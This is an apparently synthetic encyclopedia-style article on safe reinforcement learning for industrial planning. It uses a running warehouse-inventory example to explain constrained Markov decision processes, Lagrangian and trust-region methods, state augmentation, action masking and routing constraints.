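# Safe reinforcement learning in real-world planning and operations

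## Planning and operations problems as learning problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, the tuning of language models, and physical operations, such as deciding how much stock to order, which power stations to start, or how far to open a coolant valve. These operational decisions must respect limits such as the space in a warehouse, the hours a generator needs between shutdown and restart, and the maximum temperature allowed in a reactor. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep decisions within such limits while the program learns, while it operates, or both.

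### A warehouse with room for 100 units

A warehouse can hold at most 100 units of one product and has 70 in stock this morning. Customers will take 10, 20, 30 or 40 units during the day, with equal probability. The manager must choose whether to order 0, 20, 40 or 60 units before knowing the day's demand. The delivery arrives at the end of the day, after the customers have gone.

The *agent* is the program that places the order. The *state* is the information that matters for the decision, here the 70 units in stock. The *action* is the size of the order, and the *reward* is the number the agent receives afterwards, such as sales revenue minus the cost of buying and storing goods. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. "Order 40 whenever stock is at 70 or below" is a crude policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase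 the total reward over many days, which may mean accepting a lower reward today.

This description is a Markov decision process, which assumes that the present state and action contain everything that helps predict the next state. If demand peaked on Fridays, the state would need to include the day of the week, and if deliveries took a week, it would also need to include the orders in transit.

The table gives the stock at the end of the day for each combination.

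| Demand | Order 0 | Order 20 | Order 40 | Order 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 (overflow) |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 (overflow) |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

When the stock starts at 70, an order of 60 overflows the warehouse on half of days, and an order of 40 never does. A reward made up only of revenue and expense does not reflect this difference in overflow.

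### The constrained Markov decision process

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every overflow, but then somebody has to decide how many sales one overflow is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps two separate accounts instead. Alongside the reward, the agent receives a *cost*, a number that records a violation: say 1 on a day when the warehouse overflows and 0 otherwise. (Money spent is expense, and belongs in the reward.) The agent then looks for the policy that solves

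$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and d is the violation budget. The expectation 𝔼 averages over everything random, including demand and any randomness in the policy. The discount factors γ and γ_c, usually a little below one, make later steps count for less. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, use the same form with one inequality for each constraint, so a plant with limits on temperature and emissions has two costs and two budgets.

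This definition limits only the average cost. Suppose the warehouse is a one-day problem with a budget of 0.1. Ordering 60 every time has an average cost of 0.5, which exceeds the budget. Ordering 60 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise has an average cost of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which meets the budget exactly. This second policy is a correct solution to the CMDP, even though it overflows the warehouse one day in ten.

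In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) also formulate nine larger industrial planning problems as CMDPs. In their supply-chain task, the state holds the stock at every site, the goods in transit, the backlog and a demand forecast. The actions are order quantities on each route, and the cost includes orders above capacity and stock outside its bounds. In their generator-scheduling task, the cost covers violations of minimum running times, ramp rates (how fast a unit may change its output) and transmission capacity. Unmet electricity demand, however, is an expense in the reward, while an excessive backlog in the supply chain counts as a violation. The person who models the problem has to decide which shortfalls to penalise in the reward and which to limit with constraints.

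### What already runs the operation

In most operations, a controller already makes these decisions. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as a merit order, which starts the cheapest power stations first until they cover demand. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that PID controllers dominate the lowest level of plant control. A PID controller adjusts a valve or heater based on the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

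For bigger plans, operators use a solver, which is software that computes a best plan from explicit equations. For example, grid operators schedule generators with mixed-integer linear programming, where on-off decisions are whole numbers and all relations are linear. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a solver repeatedly. At each step, the controller measures the state, plans some distance ahead with a model of the plant, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. Both methods include the limits as equations, so the plan respects them whenever the model allows it, but a neural network does not respect limits by default.

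Speed is the easiest argument for using learning in these problems. A textbook, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), explains that deep reinforcement learning moves computation from the moment of control to training. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a simulated house with a heat pump, MPC took about 4 seconds per decision and a learned policy took 22 microseconds. Both were fast enough because the heat pump needed a new setting only every 15 minutes, so the difference would matter only in problems where the solver misses its deadline.

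Generator scheduling is a better candidate. With 51 generators, there are more than two quadrillion on-off combinations for each hour, and *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers have increasing difficulty finishing in the time available. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested learning on a system of that size over 72 hours. Agents trained from scratch produced schedules 39–64% more expensive than the optimum. A merit-order rule came within 1.6–7% of the optimum, or 10–24% after adding a penalty for unmet demand.

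The researchers attribute the poor result to exploration. During training, an agent occasionally switches generators at random, and unmet demand carries a very large penalty, so it learns to keep spare generators running in case its own random switching causes a shortfall. The agents ended up running about twice as many units as the optimum needed. Agents that first imitated the solver's plans and then trained further, cautiously, came within 2.6% of the optimum. The most useful result came from combining the learned policy with the solver. When the researchers fixed the decisions the policy made with high confidence and left the rest to the solver, the solver finished 3.8–8.5 times faster, with plans within 0.10–0.25% of the best. All of these experiments assumed perfect knowledge of future demand, wind and sun, so they show how the methods handle large problems but not how they handle uncertainty.

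Uncertainty is the argument one hears most often, and I think it is usually put too broadly.

Random disturbances also hurt a learned policy. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a two-part test, run before any training, of whether learning is likely to help. The first part compares ordinary model predictive control (MPC) with an MPC that knows every disturbance in advance. If advance knowledge barely improves performance, learning has little to offer. If it improves performance a lot, the second part checks whether the model's errors depend on the state and action, because pure noise contains no pattern to learn.

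MPC beat learning on four of five small benchmarks. In one, a chemical reactor, the model had the wrong reaction rates, but the process was slow enough for MPC to compensate. In another, a pole balanced on a cart under random noise, knowing the noise in advance would have helped a great deal, but it could not be predicted. Learning won in all five training runs when friction and an uneven track pushed the cart in a regular way that the model left out. Passing the test does not guarantee success, since one of the two learning algorithms failed to train at all on this last problem. Bloor and colleagues also describe work on bioreactors in which a learned policy outperformed MPC in three case studies with random and irregular dynamics, so learning can also win beyond toy problems.

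### Three ways to sort constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, with the CMDP's average budget at the lenient end. Hard constraints are at the strict end and require the cost to stay within its threshold at every step with probability 1. Limits on the chance of any violation during a whole run fall in between. A budget on the average number of violations can enforce such a limit, because the chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. If a policy overflows the warehouse 0.05 times a month on average, the chance of any overflow in a given month is at most 5%.

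In principle, setting the budget to zero turns a limit on the average into a hard constraint, since costs are never negative and can average zero only if they are always zero. But a controller may be unable to meet that budget, as happened in the heat-pump study. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their constrained learners a budget of zero, and the learners still left the house outside its comfort range by 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree too warm or too cold for one hour), compared with 4.3 for the strictest MPC. No controller could have reached zero, because a test could begin with the house already outside the range and the house had no cooling. The strict versions also used more energy than the most heavily penalised lenient ones, about 7% more for MPC and about 30% more for the learners.

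**Known in advance or learned.** The warehouse limit is a known constraint: a planner can check it by adding the order to the stock, subtracting the smallest possible demand and comparing the result with 100. Other limits can be found only by running the process or a simulation of it. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015) separates these two groups and adds hidden constraints, where a simulation fails without indicating why. Learning a limit from plant records is hard. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that violations are rare in the logs of a well-run system, and that operators often take a limit so much for granted that they never write it down.

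Limits may apply during training or only in deployment. Some algorithms break the limits while they learn but produce a final policy that respects them. That is acceptable if all the learning happens in a simulator that resembles the real system.

Bloor and colleagues conclude that process industries typically need hard constraints in both phases. One reason is that a hundred cool batches do not make up for one in which the reactor overheats and ruptures, but a CMDP would count them as offsetting it. The other is that exploratory actions on a live plant operate real valves, and if one destroys the equipment, there is often no other plant on which to try again. Standard learning algorithms assume that the agent can eventually return to any earlier state, and Wachi and colleagues observe that this assumption fails after a catastrophic action.

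*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where one violation would be catastrophic, as with voltage limits in power systems, and softer limits for preferences and for small excesses that the system can recover from. Enforcing hard limits requires an accurate model and tends to make the controller overcautious. A limit on average stock is reasonable for a warehouse that can move surplus boxes into a rented shed, but a hard limit is needed if the boxes contain flammable solvent and the storage licence allows at most 100.

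### The nine challenges of 2019

Safety was one item on a longer list when Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, then at Google and DeepMind, asked why reinforcement learning did so well in simulation and so seldom left it. Their nine challenges became a standard statement of the problem:

1. learning from the existing controller's records, without trial actions;
2. learning on the real system from few samples;
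3. coping with very many continuous measurements and controls;
4. respecting safety constraints that the agent should never, or only rarely, violate;
5. acting when part of the state is invisible or changes over time, as when a pump wears out;
6. pursuing goals that are vague, or that conflict;
7. explaining decisions to the people who run the system;
8. deciding in time for the next control step;
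9. handling delays in sensors, equipment and rewards.

These difficulties interact. For example, a delayed sensor can report a temperature violation after the agent has taken several more steps in the wrong direction. In a follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built several of the difficulties into simulated control tasks and trained two leading algorithms of the time on them. Both algorithms failed quickly when the difficulties were combined, even at mild settings.

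Algorithms have since improved, but Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) still find in *DEPLOY-RL* that learned policies often beat classical controllers in simulation yet rarely reach production in safety-critical processes. They attribute this to the lack of a principled way to decide, with a known risk of error, whether a finished policy is safe enough to deploy.

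## Training against a violation budget

The simplest way to keep an agent within a limit is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each violation. Suppose the warehouse has 70 units in stock, and ordering 60 earns 6 more a day than ordering 40 but causes an overflow on half of days. With a penalty of λ per overflow, the advantage of ordering 60 is 6 − 0.5λ a day. The agent therefore orders 60 every day at a penalty of 5, overflowing the warehouse half the time, and orders 40 every day at a penalty of 20, never overflowing it. It switches between the two orders at a penalty of 12, and no penalty above or below 12 produces the 0.1 overflows a day that the manager's budget allows.

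The threshold of 12 is easy to calculate here because the example has two sensible actions and known odds. On a real plant, the threshold depends on what the agent has yet to learn. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right penalty for a desired level of safety can't be calculated before training. The margin for error can be small. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot committed a very large number of violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

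The right penalty also depends on the units of reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the right penalty by the same constant. If the warehouse switches from dollars to cents, the threshold moves from 12 to 1,200.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but learn its size during training. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, J_c(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the violation budget. The combined objective is

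$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The method searches for the policy with the largest L when λ is set, for each policy, to the value that makes L smallest. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit, which rules the policy out. If a policy stays within the budget, L is smallest when λ is zero, where it equals the reward. The method therefore selects the policy with the highest reward among those within the budget.

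Training alternates between two steps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(\nabla J_r-\lambda\nabla J_c\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, ∇ for the direction in which a small change in θ raises a quantity fastest, and η and α for step sizes. The first step is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus λ times the cost. The second raises the penalty λ when the cost of recent episodes is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under budget.

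In the warehouse, let p be the probability of ordering 60 instead of 40. Measured against always ordering 40, the policy earns 6p a day and overflows 0.5p times a day, so

$$L=6p-\lambda(0.5p-0.1)=p\,(6-0.5\lambda)+0.1\lambda .$$

At λ = 12 the first term vanishes and L equals 1.2 for every p, so the right multiplier alone does not determine the policy. The best policy uses the largest p that meets the budget, 0.5p ≤ 0.1, which is p = 0.2. It orders 60 on 20% of days and 40 on the rest, and earns 1.2 a day more than always ordering 40. This is the mixed policy from the CMDP example, which meets the budget but still overflows on one day in ten, or about 36 days a year.

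The multiplier is also useful because it measures how much more could be earned by loosening the budget slightly. Allowing another 0.01 overflows a day would earn another 0.12, or 12 per extra overflow. If clearing up an overflow costs only 8, a manager can conclude that the budget is too tight.

Suppose the learner cannot randomise and always picks the better order at the current multiplier, and that λ starts at 11.95 with a step size of 1. The learner orders 60, which exceeds the budget by 0.4 and raises λ to 12.35. It then orders 40, and λ falls by 0.1 at each update until it returns to 11.95, where the learner orders 60 again. One update in five uses the larger order, so the average cost over the cycle meets the budget. But if an engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, the warehouse will overflow either half the time or never, depending on where in the cycle training stopped.

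A policy that can randomise avoids the jumps, but it can still oscillate. Stooke and colleagues identify the plain multiplier update as integral control, the part of a PID controller that responds to accumulated error. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they show that the policy and the multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring, and that the curvature of the reward and the cost supplies the friction. In the warehouse, the reward and the cost are both linear in p, so there is no friction. With very small steps, p and λ therefore circle around p = 0.2 and λ = 12 indefinitely.

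Large networks add a delay. The policy keeps ordering 60 for a while after λ has passed 12, so λ overshoots and the policy then becomes too cautious. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calls this the dual-lag effect.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to use the other two parts of a PID controller as well:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\ J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

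I is the running total of the excess cost, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. The K_P term responds immediately to the current excess, and in the warehouse it supplies the damping that was missing. The K_D term raises the penalty when cost is rising, even before it reaches the budget, and does nothing when cost is falling. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, a large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

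The plain Lagrangian method's guarantee covers only the policy it reaches at the end of training. Proofs that this final policy stays within the budget have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore produce many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues note.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Before each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) predicts the violations a candidate policy would incur and rules out candidates that would exceed the budget. It does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. In Achiam and colleagues' version, one update goes as follows.

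1. Run the current policy π_k and record the episodes. From them, estimate the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state. Estimate a cost advantage A_c in the same way.
2. Predict the cost of a candidate policy π from these records, using the states that the current policy visited and the actions that the candidate would take there:

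$$J_c(\pi)\approx J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big].$$

3. Consider only candidates in a *trust region* around the current policy. Their action probabilities may differ from the current ones by at most δ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
4. Among those candidates, find the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. To make this tractable for a network with thousands of parameters, CPO treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the divergence as quadratic. It then computes fresh multipliers for this one update.
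5. Check the proposed policy against the recorded data, and shorten the step until it passes.
6. If no candidate in the trust region seems able to meet the budget, ignore reward and take a step that only reduces cost.

In the one-day warehouse, CPO starts from p = 0.1 and raises p until it reaches either 0.2 or the edge of the trust region. The prediction in step 2 is exact because today's order cannot change the states the agent sees. Over several days, ordering more today leaves more stock tomorrow, so the candidate policy reaches states that the old policy rarely visited, and the prediction becomes less accurate.

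Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of only 0.1 would allow a cost 140 above the budget. For comparison, the usual budget in the robot benchmarks is 25. The theorem is a good argument for small steps, but a plant operator could hardly write its number into a safety case.

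It also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution in step 4, but the working algorithm uses samples and approximations. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. They also derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within the budget if the first one was, but its steps are too small to be practical when the discount factor is close to 1.

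In its original experiments, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) stayed within its limits better than a Lagrangian learner. Ray and colleagues later found that Lagrangian learners did this better than CPO on harder robot tasks, and attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) is a newer attempt to fix the trust region. Its algorithm, C-TRPO, changes how the learner measures the distance between policies. It adds a barrier term that grows steeply towards the edge of the budget, so that the trust region contains only policies within the budget. In theory, every policy during training then satisfies the constraint, but the learner still has to estimate the cost from samples. When Belouadah and colleagues ran C-TRPO on nine simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25, it finished with average costs between 28 and 35 on three of them.

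### Simpler updates

Step 4 of CPO takes the most computation because it requires the inverse of a matrix with one row for every parameter in the network. CPO approximates this inverse, which adds another source of error. Several algorithms avoid the matrix.

FOCOPS first asks what the best update would be if the policy could be any rule at all, not just one that the network can represent. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, show that the answer has a simple form:

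$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

The update multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that rises with the action's reward and falls with its cost, both measured relative to the average. The multiplier ν sets the weight on cost, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities change. In the warehouse, one update multiplies the odds of ordering 60 rather than 40 by e^((6 − 0.5ν)/τ). With ν = 10 and τ = 2, the odds grow by 65%, and with ν = 12 they don't change.

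FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π\*. It adjusts ν with the same rise-and-fall rule as the Lagrangian method and keeps τ fixed. CPO's bound also holds for the ideal policy π\* if the current policy is within the budget. The network only approximates π\*, so the bound holds only approximately for the network's policy.

P3O, short for penalised proximal policy optimisation, goes back to a fixed penalty but charges it only on cost above the budget. It maximises

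$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

This small change solves the problem that the ordinary penalty had in the warehouse. Take κ = 20. Up to p = 0.2 the penalty is zero and every increase in p earns money at a rate of 6. Beyond 0.2 each increase still earns 6 but costs 10, so the maximum sits exactly at 0.2. Any κ above 12 gives the same answer. With κ = 10 the agent would order 60 every day. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result: the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions once κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. (A squared penalty lacks this property. In the warehouse, a penalty of κ/2 times the squared excess would leave the policy over budget by 12/κ, as long as κ is above 30.)

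Nobody knows the optimal multiplier in advance, and setting κ very high to be sure it is large enough can lead to larger errors. Like CPO, P3O evaluates a new policy on states that the old one visited, and the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that rescaling the advantages to a standard range let one value of κ work across their tasks.

Objective switching uses no penalty, so there is no multiplier whose step size needs tuning. The algorithm in *CRPO* (2020) checks the constraints before each update. If one is over budget, the update aims to reduce that cost, and otherwise it aims to improve reward. In the warehouse, the rule would raise p until the measured overflow rate passed 0.1, then lower p again, so p would hover around 0.2. However, the decision to switch depends on an estimate of the cost, so a run of lucky days can make an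 over-budget policy look acceptable.

Belouadah and colleagues combine several of these ideas in CSPO. It keeps the Lagrangian multiplier and adds a temporary correction whenever the policy is over budget:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}},\qquad g=J_c-d .$$

Here α is between 0 and 1, and the denominator measures how steeply the cost responds to a change in the policy. The steeper the cost, the smaller the change needed to return to the budget, and the more easily a strong correction would overshoot. If the warehouse policy orders 60 every day, the excess cost is 0.4 and the slope is 0.5, so the shortest way back is to reduce p by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, from 1 to 0.2. CSPO's correction is meant to cover a fraction α of that distance without waiting for λ to increase.

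CSPO finished within the budget on all nine robot tasks, while CPO finished above it on four. CSPO deliberately recovers more slowly where the cost is steep. On the humanoid robot, recovery took about six rounds of training there, compared with two where the cost was flat. The method needs a good estimate of the cost's slope, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous. This is a real limitation in operations, where violations are typically rare events such as an overflow or a tripped generator. The convergence result also assumes that reward and cost change smoothly with the policy's parameters and that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget.

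### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

All the methods so far limit only an average. Suppose the manager can tolerate three overflows in a 30-day month, because the neighbouring shed has room for three. If every day starts with 70 units, the policy that orders 60 with probability 0.2 causes three overflows a month on average, but more than three in about 35% of months. It cannot do better because its only input is the stock level, so on the 20th of the month it still orders 60 with probability 0.2, whether the warehouse has overflowed five times that month or never.

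Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the missing information to the state. A new variable z starts at the budget d and shrinks with every violation:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

Without discounting, z is the part of the budget that remains. Once z falls below zero, the method replaces the normal reward with a large penalty at every step. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a slightly bigger state, so any standard learning algorithm can work on it. Sootla and colleagues implemented the change as a wrapper around the simulator and left the learning algorithms almost untouched.

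With this extra variable, the warehouse agent can order 60 until the third overflow and 40 for the rest of the month. The third overflow comes after six days on average, so the agent places the larger order on about six days in 30 and earns the same as the randomising policy, but it never exceeds three overflows. The stricter guarantee doesn't reduce earnings here because every day is alike. In general it does reduce reward, and Sootla and colleagues saw some loss in their experiments.

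The theory covers an infinite penalty. If some policy achieves a finite result under that penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. This guarantee applies only if staying within the budget is possible, and it was not possible for the heat-pump house, which had a budget of zero.

In computation, the penalty must be finite. The theorem shows that the best value achievable with a finite penalty approaches the ideal value as the penalty grows, assuming that rewards are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. An order quantity easily meets the condition on actions, but a machine that jams abruptly at some threshold may violate the continuity condition. The theorem also does not guarantee that a neural network will find the best policy.

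In practice the limit holds in almost every episode. On a simulated pendulum, all test episodes stayed within the budget, while a few exceeded it on more complicated robot tasks. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 on a double pendulum reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget, but the number rose again at penalties of 10,000 and more, probably because such large values destabilized training. CPO and a Lagrangian learner also met the budget on average on the double pendulum, but the average was misleading because they stayed under the budget from some starting positions and exceeded it from others.

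When the researchers removed z from the state but kept the penalty, the double-pendulum policy became overly conservative and left much of its budget unused. Keeping z also let them train a single policy that works for a range of budgets, by drawing a random budget at the start of each episode. An operator could then tighten the limit without retraining.

A monthly budget doesn't suit a warehouse well, though. The agent can use up whatever is left on the 30th and get a new budget on the 1st, so six overflows could fall within two weeks. Many operations also have no natural end. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies state augmentation to that setting, where reward and cost are averaged over an unending run.

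### Violations during training

Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not address violations during training. The agent learns from the penalty for exhausting the budget only after it has exhausted the budget. Every algorithm in this section has the same difficulty, because each learns what to avoid from recorded costs. Ray and colleagues observe that learners without a memory of past data are most affected, since they must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. They suggest algorithms that reuse old experience or learn a model of the system.

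CPO and C-TRPO come closest to an exception, since their theory covers the policies used during training as well as the final one. But the theory requires a starting policy within the budget, and an untrained network may not provide one. A network that picks each of the four order sizes equally often overflows the warehouse on 12.5% of days, which is already too many. Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would limit only each policy's average number of violations. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000. A run that met this budget exactly throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps, which do no harm in a simulator.

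## Removing or correcting infeasible actions

If a program can check a limit in advance, the agent does not have to learn it by trial and error. In the warehouse, an order of 60 on a day of low demand could bring the stock to 70 − 10 + 60 = 120, over the limit of 100, so the program removes that order before the policy chooses. The agent then never overflows the warehouse, even on its first day of training. The manager gives up some profit, because the check also rules out the policy of ordering 60 on one day in five, which met the violation budget.

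### Masks

A mask changes the network's scores for infeasible actions before the last step of the calculation, in which the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the orders 0, 20, 40 and 60 all have the same score, each has a probability of 25%. If 60 is infeasible, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million, whose exponential is practically zero. The other three orders then have a probability of one third each.

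Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the standard learning update remains correct for the masked policy if the program computes it from the masked probabilities. This holds because the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations have a derivative. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the update doesn't change a masked action's score.

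The same study also compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game, where the agent had to pick a map square containing a unit it could command. On the largest map, a random pick was valid about 0.3% of the time. Agents with masks scored 40 points on every map. Penalised agents reached 40 only on the smallest map, and with only one of the four penalty sizes. On the larger maps, they averaged at most 1 point.

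Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain one reason why penalties do so badly. In the warehouse, an order of 60 fits only when the stock is 50 or less. If a penalised agent spends its early training with more stock than that, every penalty for ordering 60 lowers that order's score. Because the network uses the same parameters at all stock levels, the score also falls for a stock of 30. When the stock later drops to 30, the agent rarely tries the order of 60 that it needs. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified network, the probability of such an action shrinks exponentially as the suppression accumulates. Rewarding the agent for random behaviour keeps the probability above a minimum but slows learning.

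An agent trained with a mask still depends on it after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the score on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, and used its predictions when the exact mask was unavailable. In their game tests, agents using the predicted mask scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 for the exact mask. An operator who can compute the exact mask (for example, from the rule that a generator must complete its minimum running time) should keep using it, because a predicted mask can be wrong.

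### Dead ends in delivery routes

Neural networks for routing usually build a route one stop at a time. They mask each infeasible stop by adding minus infinity to its score, as *Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver* (2026) describes. If a van has limited space, checking whether a stop is feasible only requires comparing that customer's parcels with the remaining space. Delivery time windows are harder to check, because visiting a stop that is reachable now may make another one unreachable later.

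*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a van that must reach stop 1 between times 1 and 4, stop 2 between 2 and 4, and stop 3 between 2 and 6. After stop 1, the van can reach either of the other stops in time, but if it goes to stop 3 first, it will miss stop 2. A mask that checks only whether the van can reach the next stop in time allows it to go to stop 3 first.

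An exact mask would have to determine whether any order of the remaining stops is still feasible. Twenty stops have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is less of a difficulty with several vans, since another van can serve a stop the first one missed.

The 2024 method by Bi and colleagues looks one step ahead and masks a stop if going there would make any other remaining stop unreachable on the next move. During training, the network is also penalized for lateness and for the number of late stops. Because the look-ahead slows training, they added a second output that learns to predict the mask, which made training 5.8 times faster on routes with 100 stops.

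The method was tested on 10,000 problems with 100 stops and tight time windows, with eight attempts at each. A network trained with the penalty alone found no feasible route for any problem. The look-ahead mask reduced failures to 16%, and learning to predict the mask reduced them to 6.5%. Looking a second step ahead reduced them only to 5.6% and increased the computing time from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

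In later work, *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets the program undo a bad choice. It starts with a mask that may allow some infeasible choices. If the van reaches a point where no permitted stop remains, the program goes back one stop, removes the choice that led there and tries another. If a feasible route exists, the program with unlimited backtracking produces only feasible routes and can produce all of them. In practice, *LMask* caps the number of backward steps, and once the program reaches the cap, the van may visit any remaining stop, even if it arrives late.

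The cap did little harm in tests. On tight 100-stop problems, LMask found a feasible route every time, while the two 2024 versions failed on 17% and 6.6%. LMask solved the whole test set in 18 seconds, while PyVRP, a conventional routing solver, took 4.3 hours. LMask's routes were only 0.21% longer than PyVRP's on these problems, and 4.2% longer on problems with moderately tight windows. Backtracking works only during planning, since a van cannot undo a delivery it has already made.

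Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, go further and accept infeasible first drafts. One part of their network builds several complete routes, and another improves the best of them in up to 20 steps. Training the two parts together teaches the first to produce drafts that the second can fix quickly. On tightly constrained 100-stop problems, the failure rate fell from about 4.5% with the 2024 method to 0.02%.

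The same paper shows that an exact mask can also hurt learning. In a problem that combined vehicle capacity, returns, route length and time windows, the strict mask removed more than 60% of the stops, so the network had few alternatives to learn from. The network's routes were 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools, a conventional solver. When the researchers relaxed the mask and penalised violations instead, the routes were 1.6% shorter than OR-Tools', and the network still found a feasible solution to every test problem.

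Conventional solvers remain a good choice when there is time to run them. In the 2024 tests, the solver LKH-3 failed on only 0.07% of problems, but it took about three minutes for one tight 100-stop route, while the network took under a second. That speed is valuable to a company that replans thousands of routes during the day, but matters little to a depot that plans one van's route overnight.

### Correcting quantities

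A mask needs a list of actions, but many operational decisions are continuous quantities. For these, the policy proposes a quantity and the program repairs it if it is infeasible. The simplest repair is clipping. If the policy proposes an order of 57.3 units and only 40 fit, the program orders 40. In two of Ramanujam and colleagues' simulated planning tasks, the program clips production batches to the materials available. It also adds a cost for the gap between the proposed and executed batches, so part of the recorded cost measures how much repair the proposals needed.

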